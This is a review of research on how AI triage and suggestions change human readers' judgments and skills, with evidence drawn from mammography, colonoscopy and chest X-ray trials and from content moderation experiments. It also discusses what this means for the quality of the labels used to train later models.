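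Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses disappeared when volunteers could correct their last response, which suggests that people were pressing the "nothing there" key out of habit. That habit is less likely to explain misses in a clinic where radiologists file reports. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to mind wandering, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

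A classifier that removes obviously healthy cases should have the opposite effect, because cancers become more common among the cases that remain. A Swedish reader study, published online in *European Radiology* in 2024, tested an extreme version of this. It used mammograms from 758 women screened at Karolinska University Hospital between 2010 and 2013. Half of the women, 379, received a breast cancer diagnosis within two years, according to the regional cancer registry. Three breast radiologists shared the work, with two reading each exam and discussing it if either flagged it. They read the exams first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial program from Lunit. Nobody told them how many of the women had cancer.

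| | Original screening | Study, without AI | Study, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61% (232 of 379) | 81% (307 of 379) | 75% (284 of 379) |
| Specificity | 98% (373 of 379) | 67% (255 of 379) | 86% (326 of 379) |
| Healthy women recalled | 6 | 124 | 53 |
| Mean reading time per exam | not measured | 21 seconds | 13 seconds |

Without AI, the study radiologists found 75 more cancers than the original screening had, but also recalled about 20 times as many healthy women. The researchers think the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was in the list and unconsciously began to flag weaker signs. In a real screening programme, a specificity of 67% would mean recalling a third of healthy women.

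The comparison with the original screening is imperfect because different radiologists did the original reads. The original radiologists also had the women's biopsy history, any symptoms the women had reported, and earlier images. The study radiologists had none of these.

Signal detection theory offers a way to see how much this matters. It separates a reader's ability to tell the two groups apart, called d′ ("d-prime"), from the amount of evidence the reader requires before saying yes, called the criterion. In its simplest version:

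d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and a d′ of 0 means guessing. If only the criterion had moved, d′ would have stayed the same, but d′ calculated from the study's counts was about 2.4 in the original screening and 1.3 in the study without AI. The study radiologists therefore flagged more readily and were also worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, probably in part because they lacked the earlier images. The base rate can explain why they flagged more readily, but it doesn't obviously explain the drop in d′.

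Pooled laboratory results also suggest that the base rate mainly moves the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their d′ did not reliably change. The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size, which is probably overestimated because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

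Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. With rare targets, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, the opposite can happen when people sort items into categories. Levari and colleagues showed that as one category became rarer, people began to include milder examples in it, an effect Caruso and colleagues call prevalence-induced concept change. This effect seldom appears in visual search, where withholding feedback usually only removes the conservative bias.

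Moderation is more like Levari's sorting task than a search for tumours, because moderators sort posts one at a time into a category with unclear boundaries and usually get no feedback. If software deletes the blatant violations first, moderators see fewer violations and may start to treat rude posts as hate speech. This prediction comes from laboratory work, and the experiments on moderators described below cannot test it because they do not vary the base rate of violations.

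The size of the change in case mix also matters. In comments reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe pointed out that if 0.4% of screened women have cancer, using triage to remove half of the exams raises the rate among the rest to only 0.8%, far below the 50% in the Swedish study. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew with the gap in base rates, but few of their studies included base rates below 1%. A radiologist who read only exams with Transpara's top score would see a larger change. In the German screening data, about one in twelve of those exams was a cancer, roughly 11 times the overall rate.

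Violation rates in moderation can be more extreme. In the earlier example of a million posts, 1% of all posts broke the rules, but 40% of flagged posts and only 0.2% of unflagged posts did. If reviewers audited a sample of unflagged posts as a separate batch, they would therefore see very few violations, and these are the conditions in which people miss things. Suppose they overlooked 30% of the violations, as the radiologists in the clinic did, and made no other mistakes. They would find 14 of the 20 violations in the sample, and the platform would estimate its classifier's sensitivity at 85% when it was really 80%. Mixing the audit posts into the ordinary queue would avoid the long run of harmless posts, but reviewers who expect violations might then mistake harmless posts for them.

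### When the classifier's answer is on the screen

In the Swedish study, radiologists switched their decisions from positive to negative 168 times after seeing the software's output, and from negative to positive only six times. After the consensus discussions, they had missed 39 cancers with AI that they had found without it, and found 16 with AI that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. They had also spared 71 healthy women a recall by using AI.

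Most of the switches involved exams that a radiologist had graded 3 on the BI-RADS scale, just below "suspicious". Of the 161 switches to negative in this group, 107 were correct and 54 missed a cancer. The radiologists hardly ever switched on exams they had graded 4 or 5. They were more likely to be misled when the signs were subtle, such as a distortion in the tissue, than when they were conspicuous, such as clusters of calcium. So the software had the most influence over borderline cases, where human labels would be most useful for training the next model.

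The researchers had set the software's threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. This threshold was much stricter than the one the radiologists had come to use on a list full of cancers, and they moved towards it. The researchers distinguish this drift, which trades one kind of error for another, from over-reliance that increases errors of every kind. By the same calculation as before, d′ rose from 1.3 to 1.8 with AI, so the radiologists also became somewhat better at telling the two groups apart.

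This drift can be useful. If several radiologists move towards one well-chosen threshold, a woman's chance of recall depends less on who reads her mammogram. The labels also become more consistent, though part of that consistency comes from the software. Because the session with AI always came second, practice with the same images could explain some of the improvement and time saved.

To isolate automation bias, an experimenter has to show people suggestions that the experimenter knows are wrong. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each shown with a BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI system but was sometimes deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and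 the most experienced about 45%.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used real software and tracked readers' eyes. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with Lunit's program. The set contained 26 cancers that the software caught, 14 that it missed, 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked and six that it correctly left unmarked.

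On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On the 14 false alarms, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, although always following the software would have lowered it. Both changes may have occurred because the readers recalled fewer women in the second round, regardless of the software's output. The Swedish radiologists' results changed in the same direction.

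Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as finding that visual search changed only where the software was wrong. In mammograms with cancers that the software had missed, eye tracking showed that readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. This difference amounts to less than one fixation in a 25-second reading, so it can hardly account for a drop of 32 percentage points by itself. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

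Taib and colleagues conclude that thresholds need careful calibration. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they want vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. A lower threshold would reduce missed cancers but put more marks on the screen. Readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none.

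The software was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in practice, and two thirds of the women had cancer, so the experiment cannot show how many more cancers a screening programme would miss by using it. Suppose the software misses 100 of 1,000 cancers. At the rates in the experiment, readers would find 71 of those 100 alone and 39 with the software, a loss of 32. They would still find more cancers overall with the software if its marks led them to more than 32 of the other 900 that they would otherwise have overlooked.

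The readers also had little experience with such software, and it is unclear which way that biases the result. People who have watched a program succeed for years may trust it more. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warns that even experienced radiologists might overlook a change in performance after a software update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI system on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients.

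Explaining the AI's output may make reviewers less likely to follow its mistakes. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with deliberately misleading AI output, and followed that output in 36.1% of the misleading cases. Adding a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the software, roughly halved the rate. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0% among the least experienced radiologists and from 30.0% to about one in six among the most experienced.

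All of these experiments used an unusually high share of wrong suggestions because they set out to study mistakes. Studies with a more ordinary mix can find a benefit. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists from 10 institutions read mammograms with and without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. With AI, they detected cancer more accurately and gave more of their attention to suspicious areas, according to RSNA (2025), the radiological society whose journal published the study. This focus helps when the software has marked the right areas, but when it has not, it could produce the misses that Taib and colleagues recorded.

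The benefit may also depend on the reader. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, contrasts the eye-tracking experiment with a study published in the same journal a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists. Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI output. This would also give a hospital an independent label for every case, if it stored the first reading as well as the final one.

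### Moderators and annotators who see suggestions

Experiments on moderation address a slightly different question, because no test can confirm the right label for a post as a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied annotation tasks in which several answers are defensible. They showed some crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions made the crowdworkers more confident but not faster. The crowdworkers adopted so many suggestions that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly.

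Schroeder and colleagues then used these labels to evaluate language models, and the models' measured performance went up. To see why, suppose that a model and an unaided person agree on 70% of posts. If people who see the model's answer adopt it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, agreement rises to 85%, even though the model hasn't improved. A platform would record the same false improvement if it scored its classifier against reviewers who could see the classifier's answer.

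Correct advice can make moderators more accurate. *BiasX* (2023) tested short explanations of the stereotype that a post implies. Compared with no explanation, explanations written by people raised moderators' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on posts whose toxicity was hard to spot and by 7.7 points on harmless posts that looked toxic.

In the *BiasX* experiment, a language model's explanations were right for only 60% of the subtly toxic posts, and moderators who saw them classified 56.4% of these posts correctly. Based on the paper's other figures, that is about half a point below the accuracy without explanations. The good explanations seem to have helped about as much as the bad ones hurt, while moderators spent four to five seconds longer on each post. Language models have improved a great deal since 2023 and would probably give fewer wrong explanations today, which would raise the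 average benefit. But nothing in the experiment suggests that moderators would catch the remaining errors.

*Power Echoes* (2026) studied moderators' bias in conflicts between a more and a less powerful party. Its 50 participants judged the same conflicts either alone or with suggestions labelled as AI-generated. The suggestions weakened four biases and removed a fifth, but they strengthened one and introduced another. The researchers had actually prepared the suggestions from real moderators' judgments and made sure they were good. The experiment shows that moderators respond to advice they believe comes from AI, but not how often they would follow bad advice.

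None of these experiments followed a platform's professional moderators through months of ordinary work. Professionals know the rules better than crowdworkers, so they should be harder to sway, but they also work under time pressure and see the same system's output all day, which could make them more likely to defer to it.

### Working without the software after getting used to it

The best evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, a related form of imaging in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. Unlike a radiologist reading a finished mammogram, the doctor also decides where to point the camera and for how long. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

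In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy that marks suspected growths on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

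The doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms hardly changed the result (odds ratio 0.69, where 1 would mean no change). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the system and were less motivated and focused without it.

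The centres also performed more examinations in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists. If the doctors were working faster, they would probably have found fewer adenomas even without losing any skill. The researchers could not check whether they were, because they had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel.

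The drop also varied between centres and doctors. At the centre with the highest initial rate, detection fell by 12 percentage points from 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be due to chance.

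In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI. This was better than the 22.4% they found without AI in the same months, but no better than their earlier unaided rate of 28.4%. If deskilling were the only cause, the software would have failed to make up for a loss that it had caused within weeks. A change in patients or working pace would lower both rates at once. The figures can't establish which explanation is right, because the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment.

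Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead, from the same numbers, that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI. These trials usually compare AI-assisted examinations with unaided ones by doctors who use AI at other times. If using AI has weakened those doctors' unaided work, the difference will be larger than AI's real benefit. In the Polish data, detection with AI was about three points higher than unaided detection in the second period, but no higher than detection in the first.

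In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the finding but preferred the term "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and put more effort into others, which is dangerous only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommend that hospitals schedule regular work with the AI switched off and track performance with and without it separately.

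Two other correspondents, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, worried that trainees might never learn to search systematically. They were also concerned about serrated lesions, growths that the Polish study's detection rate did not count. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that the study was hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial in Norway, described in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in a fixed sequence, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies that found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

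| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the increase among less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. After the AI was removed, neither group differed reliably from its starting point. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes an effect as large as the Polish estimate but still allows a drop of about five percentage points.

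Both results may be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling could fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and the number of advanced adenomas per examination in Poland stayed the same. A decline limited to detecting the smallest growths would fit both results and matter less to patients.

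The Norwegian result is less reassuring about beginners than it looks. The beginners' examinations in the last phase took place, on average, almost two years after their first colonoscopy in the study, and people at that stage normally improve with practice. A doctor whose results stayed level over that time may have lost some skill through using the software and regained it through experience. Three of the seven beginners also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

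A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved further, even when working without AI, while those with lower rates stayed about the same. The research team included developers of the software, and other changes over the three years could have caused the improvement.

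*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, reports that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in examinations without AI. The rate of invasive cancer in those examinations was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The study did not assign patients at random, so sicker patients may have had more of the examinations without AI. But the letter still points to a weakness in most of this research, since the total number of growths found can stay level or rise while doctors miss more of the important ones.

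AI may also help train doctors. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors whose initial training included AI later performed better on their own than conventionally trained doctors. But they compared only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could have produced the difference.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Given the Norwegian and Japanese results as well, a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors looks unlikely, but a smaller or temporary one remains possible. Even a small or temporary loss would affect labels, because a hospital that alternates between AI and unaided work would collect its "independent" human labels when doctors work without AI, the condition in which the Polish doctors performed worst.

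There seems to be no comparable before-and-after study of content moderators. A platform could run one cheaply by testing reviewers on the same kind of gold set, without automated suggestions, before it introduces a new system and again some months later.

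## Trials and routine use of AI triage in medical imaging

To find out how reducing human reading would change the number of cancers a screening programme finds, researchers have to either change how a working programme reads its images or run software alongside it, then wait to see which patients turn out to be ill. Several groups have done this for mammograms and chest X-rays.

### One radiologist instead of two

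*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, the Swedish trial of the AI system Transpara. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading without AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read each exam that Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read each exam that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

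*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that about 90% of the exams in the AI group had only one human reader. At that rate, 100 exams need about 110 readings instead of 200 with double reading, which fits the 44% cut in reading that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports. A human read every exam. Jessie Gommers says in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the trial does not support replacing health professionals with AI, because the method still needs at least one radiologist.

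| | Double reading without AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 89 | 75 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the interval cancer rate. The trial had a non-inferiority design, which means it tested whether the rate in the AI group was at most 20% higher than in the control group. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the control rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so the AI strategy met the non-inferiority criterion.

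The confidence interval also includes 1, so the drop from 93 interval cancers to 82 could be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, calls the drop nonsignificant. MASAI gives good evidence that a programme can omit most second readings without a large rise in interval cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

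The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if just as many appear later. With the control group's rate of interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and its value depends on how many of those cancers would ever have harmed the women.

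There are some reasons to think that many of the extra cancers would have caused harm. The expert panel points out that most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless. But *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* notes that there is no direct evidence yet on whether AI in screening improves survival.

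Most labels in the AI group came from a single radiologist who could see the software's marks, but in the control group radiologists double-read about 53,000 exams without AI. A programme that adopts AI triage for everyone has no such control group, so it stops producing labels that are independent of the software.

### Low-risk mammograms that nobody needs to read

AITIC, a trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot in Córdoba, Spain, tested a more drastic design, in which exams that the Transpara software classified as low risk counted as normal without a human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared this strategy with having two radiologists independently read every exam, using both strategies on the same 31,301 women, screened between March 2022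 and January 2024.

The AI strategy needed 63.6% less reading by radiologists. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under standard reading, an increase of 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%) that showed superior detection. It also recalled 14.8% more women (9.0% to 20.6%), failing the non-inferiority test for recalls. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) gives the recall rates as 4.8% and 5.5% and describes the result as non-inferior, but the trial's own abstract reports that non-inferiority was not shown.

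These rates amount to about 220 extra recalls and 31 extra cancers detected, or seven recalls for each additional cancer, which is about the same yield as for ordinary recalls. Ilse Vejborg, who heads the screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region, estimates in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) that one recall examination takes as long as 30 to 50 single readings. If that also holds in Spain, the extra recalls used up between a sixth and just over a quarter of the time that the AI strategy saved.

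The results also differed by type of image. With ordinary digital mammography, detection and recalls both rose. With digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered picture, both stayed about the same while reading fell by 65.5%. A clinic that uses tomosynthesis might therefore save reading time without extra recalls, but it probably wouldn't find more cancers.

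AITIC applied both strategies to every woman's exam, so two radiologists read even the exams that the AI strategy would have cleared without a human reader. If they suspected a cancer in one of these exams, the clinic could investigate it and count it as a miss for the AI strategy. Routine use would end this check, as it would with the earlier Swedish "rule-out" design.

The paired design also limits what later diagnoses can show. The AI strategy found more cancers than standard reading, so the clinics must have followed up some women whom only the AI strategy recalled. Because either strategy could lead to follow-up, both had usually missed any cancer that appeared later. To compare interval cancers between the strategies, researchers would have to assign some women to the AI strategy alone. MASAI did assign women to separate groups, but at least one person still read every mammogram. Neither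 trial measured what happens to women whose mammograms no person reads.

Data from Denmark's Capital Region provide an estimate of how much the last reader adds. Since November 2021, a single radiologist has read each exam that Transpara rates as low risk. Vejborg reports that by the end of 2022 these radiologists had recalled 215 of 53,438 women and found 14 cancers. That is about one cancer in 3,800 low-risk exams, or roughly 2% of the cancers the programme would have found at its usual detection rate. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a similar estimate from 30,724 Norwegian tomosynthesis exams. If radiologists had read only the high-risk exams, they would have done about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

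All 14 Danish cancers were new or had changed since each woman's previous exam. Only the radiologists could compare the new images with the earlier ones. In the Norwegian study, giving the software the earlier images as well made no significant difference to its accuracy.

A loss of 2 or 3% is small compared with the 15% gain in detection in AITIC, and a programme could reasonably accept it. But the 14 cancers could also be the most useful cases for training the next version of the software, and the programme has them only because a person looked at 53,438 exams that the software had classified as safe.

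### Chest X-rays that software calls normal

Doctors order chest X-rays for many reasons, and a "normal" result has to rule out dozens of conditions rather than one. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial program, Annalise CXR Enterprise, at five NHS hospital sites in the UK for 12 months. In this silent trial, radiologists reported the X-rays as usual. The researchers used language-processing software to turn the written reports into labels, then compared the labels with the program's output.

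The program classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays (20%) as normal. Its sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 97% and its specificity was 35%, so it still sent most normal X-rays to radiologists. At this cautious setting, a hospital's radiologists would have at most a fifth fewer X-rays to read.

About 750 of the X-rays that the program classified as normal had reports labelled as abnormal. Experts reviewed the disagreements between the program and the report labels, and set aside 412 in which the language software had mislabelled the report. If all 412 were among the 750, more than half of the program's apparent misses were labelling errors. The experts judged 31 of the remaining misses clinically significant, mostly subtle or overlapping lesions.

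Storey and colleagues give the rate of significant misses as 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 X-rays. But the program would have sent most of those X-rays to a radiologist. The 31 misses were 0.25%, or one in 400, of the 12,422 X-rays it called normal, and this is the more relevant rate for a patient whose X-ray would go unread.

The true rate could be higher. Checking only the disagreements can clear the program of an apparent mistake, but it can't reveal a lesion that both the program and the radiologist overlooked, or an abnormal report that the language software labelled as normal. Someone would have to recheck some of the apparent agreements to find those errors.

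Miss rates per X-ray can also hide large differences between programs. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* includes three very large studies, which used radiologists' reports as the reference standard.

| | X-rays | Called normal by software | Abnormal among those | Share of all abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, preventive exams | 575,549 | 315,491 | 290 (0.09%) | 0.1% |
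| United Arab Emirates, visa applicants | 1,309,443 | 936,252 | 749 (0.08%) | 3.8% |
| India, several sites | 1,012,851 | 1,010,825 | 1,011 (0.10%) | 33.3% |

In all three, about one in 1,000 X-rays that the software classified as normal was abnormal. Yet the Indian software missed a third of all abnormal X-rays, while the Moscow software missed hardly any. Only 0.3% of the Indian X-rays were abnormal, so a program that classified every X-ray as normal would have been wrong about only 0.3% of them.

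The Moscow figures imply that the software flagged 260,058 X-rays with no false alarms and that 45% of people at preventive check-ups had an abnormal X-ray, although the same review puts the usual range at 1% to 20%. The calculation may have counted every X-ray sent to a radiologist as abnormal, which would explain both results. That would make the specificity of 100% meaningless, but it wouldn't affect the count of 290 misses.

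The reviewers conclude that such software is ready for clinical use, but they rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Only two of the 11 studies they reviewed were prospective, and only the Moscow one took place under real working conditions. The Moscow study's first author, Yuriy Vasilev, is also first author of the review.

When software only reorders the queue, humans still label every image, but patients may not benefit. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in the UK, tested whether moving suspicious chest X-rays to the front would speed up lung cancer diagnosis and treatment. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) report no significant effect on these times for X-rays requested by family doctors, and advise against using AI to prioritise them. A likely reason is that the wait for an X-ray to be read is only one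 of several before treatment.

### Where people read less in late 2026

Denmark's Capital Region is among the best-documented examples of routine AI use reducing the number of readings by radiologists. Before the region introduced the AI software Transpara, researchers simulated several ways of using it on 114,421 past exams. When the software read every exam alone at the radiologists' sensitivity, false positives rose from 2,107 to 5,825. When it replaced the radiologists only for the lowest-risk exams and recalled the highest-risk women directly, sensitivity was about one percentage point lower than with double reading, and false positives fell by a quarter.

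The region still had one radiologist read each low-risk exam and two read each of the others, and the software cannot call anyone back by itself. Radiologists always make the final decision, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*.

Lauritzen and colleagues compared 156,151 women screened with AI in Denmark with about 115,000 screened before its introduction. The amount of reading fell by 36%, while detection rose from 6.5 to 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women and specificity rose from 97.9% to 98.3%. They also report that sensitivity rose from 69.7% to 73.3% and that interval cancers fell from 30.3% to 26.7% of all cancers. These are the same result, because sensitivity and the share of interval cancers add up to 100% in each period. The figures imply about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women in both periods, so the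 improvement in sensitivity, as in MASAI, came largely from finding more cancers at screening.

Without random assignment, some of the extra detection could have other causes. For example, if women waited longer between screenings after the change, more cancers would have had time to grow. Vejborg's early data suggest that longer waits don't explain the whole increase, because detection also rose from 0.64% to 0.96% among women who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years.

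Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, and Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, describes the technical requirements as modest. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women at 12 sites that kept double reading but let radiologists choose whether to use AI. Radiologists who used it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The gain may partly reflect which radiologists chose to use the software and for which exams.

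The UK is still testing whether software can replace the second reader of mammograms, in a trial that will include 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). Halving the number of human readings may not halve the work, because other readers must arbitrate when the software and the remaining reader disagree. In the studies covered by the systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, the change in arbitrations under such designs ranged from a 21% decrease to a 305% increase, depending partly on the software's threshold.

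AI reading without a radiologist remains much rarer. Carey, in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, reports on a debate at a radiology conference in December 2025. Warren Gefter, a retired head of chest radiology at the University of Pennsylvania, argued against full autonomy but said that AI was already reading autonomously for narrow tasks, such as identifying normal chest X-rays. He also gave the example of tuberculosis screening in places with many cases and few doctors, where X-rays might otherwise go unread. The moderator, Shah Islam, described only a few paid deployments of chest X-ray AI in the NHS.

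His opponent, Saurabh Jha, also of the University of Pennsylvania, compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine produces and no pathologist repeats. The comparison works only if someone regularly checks the machine. A laboratory can run a sample with a known count through its analyser every morning. A hospital could similarly test its AI on old X-rays, but their labels would come from earlier human readings, and people would need to label new X-rays as patients and scanners changed.

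### Diagnoses that arrive later

Biopsies and cancer registries both supply labels based on tissue rather than on a reader's opinion, but only registries are independent of the triage. A woman has a biopsy after screening because someone recalled her, so a programme that relied on biopsies alone would have the verification bias described earlier. A registry records cancers however they were found. If a woman finds a cancerous lump a year after software passed her mammogram, the programme can match the registry entry to the exam and correct the exam's label.

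In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres. They excluded about 9% because Google's software couldn't process the exams or the records were unclear. For the rest, they replaced the second reader's past decisions with the software's, and 22 readers arbitrated the cases that needed it. The researchers knew from 39 months of follow-up which women had later developed cancer.

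Overall, the AI strategy was non-inferior to two human readers on both sensitivity and specificity. Reading fell by 46% once the excluded exams were counted, although arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. Arbitration removed most of the flags on women who went on to have interval cancers, which is not visible in the overall result. With the AI strategy, the first reader or the software had flagged 32.4% of these women before arbitration, and only 8.8% remained flagged afterwards. With two human readers, the share fell from 15.4% to 5.9%.

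In total, the arbiters overruled the software on 93 women who did have cancer or later developed it. They had some reason to, because the software had marked the wrong place for 36 of the 84 women whose cancer's location was known. Earlier images were available for three quarters of the 93, and the arbiters said these had changed their decision in about two thirds of those cases. Earlier images helped radiologists in Denmark find cancers that the software had missed, but here they may have been part of the reason arbiters judged real cancers to be harmless.

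A model trained on these decisions soon after arbitration would treat the 93 exams as negatives, and so learn to ignore signs that the earlier model had correctly flagged in at least some of them. The correct labels could be available for training four years later.

Some tumours grow quickly after a normal exam, so an interval cancer does not prove that anyone made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 31.1%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 cases and classified 17% as clear misses, 41% as true negatives and the rest as showing minimal signs. A programme that relabelled every such mammogram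 as "cancer" would therefore train its software to find tumours in many images that show none. Someone has to review the images first, and knowing that a cancer followed makes faint signs easier for them to see.

Even a label assigned later can depend on how closely doctors watch a patient. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined women who had had breast surgery or carried a biopsy marker. Of the 18 cancers found after a normal screening, nine were found only because the women were at high risk and had extra MRI scans. Without those scans, some of the cancers would have been found later or not within the study period, and the screening would have appeared to miss fewer cancers. The software had located three of the 18.

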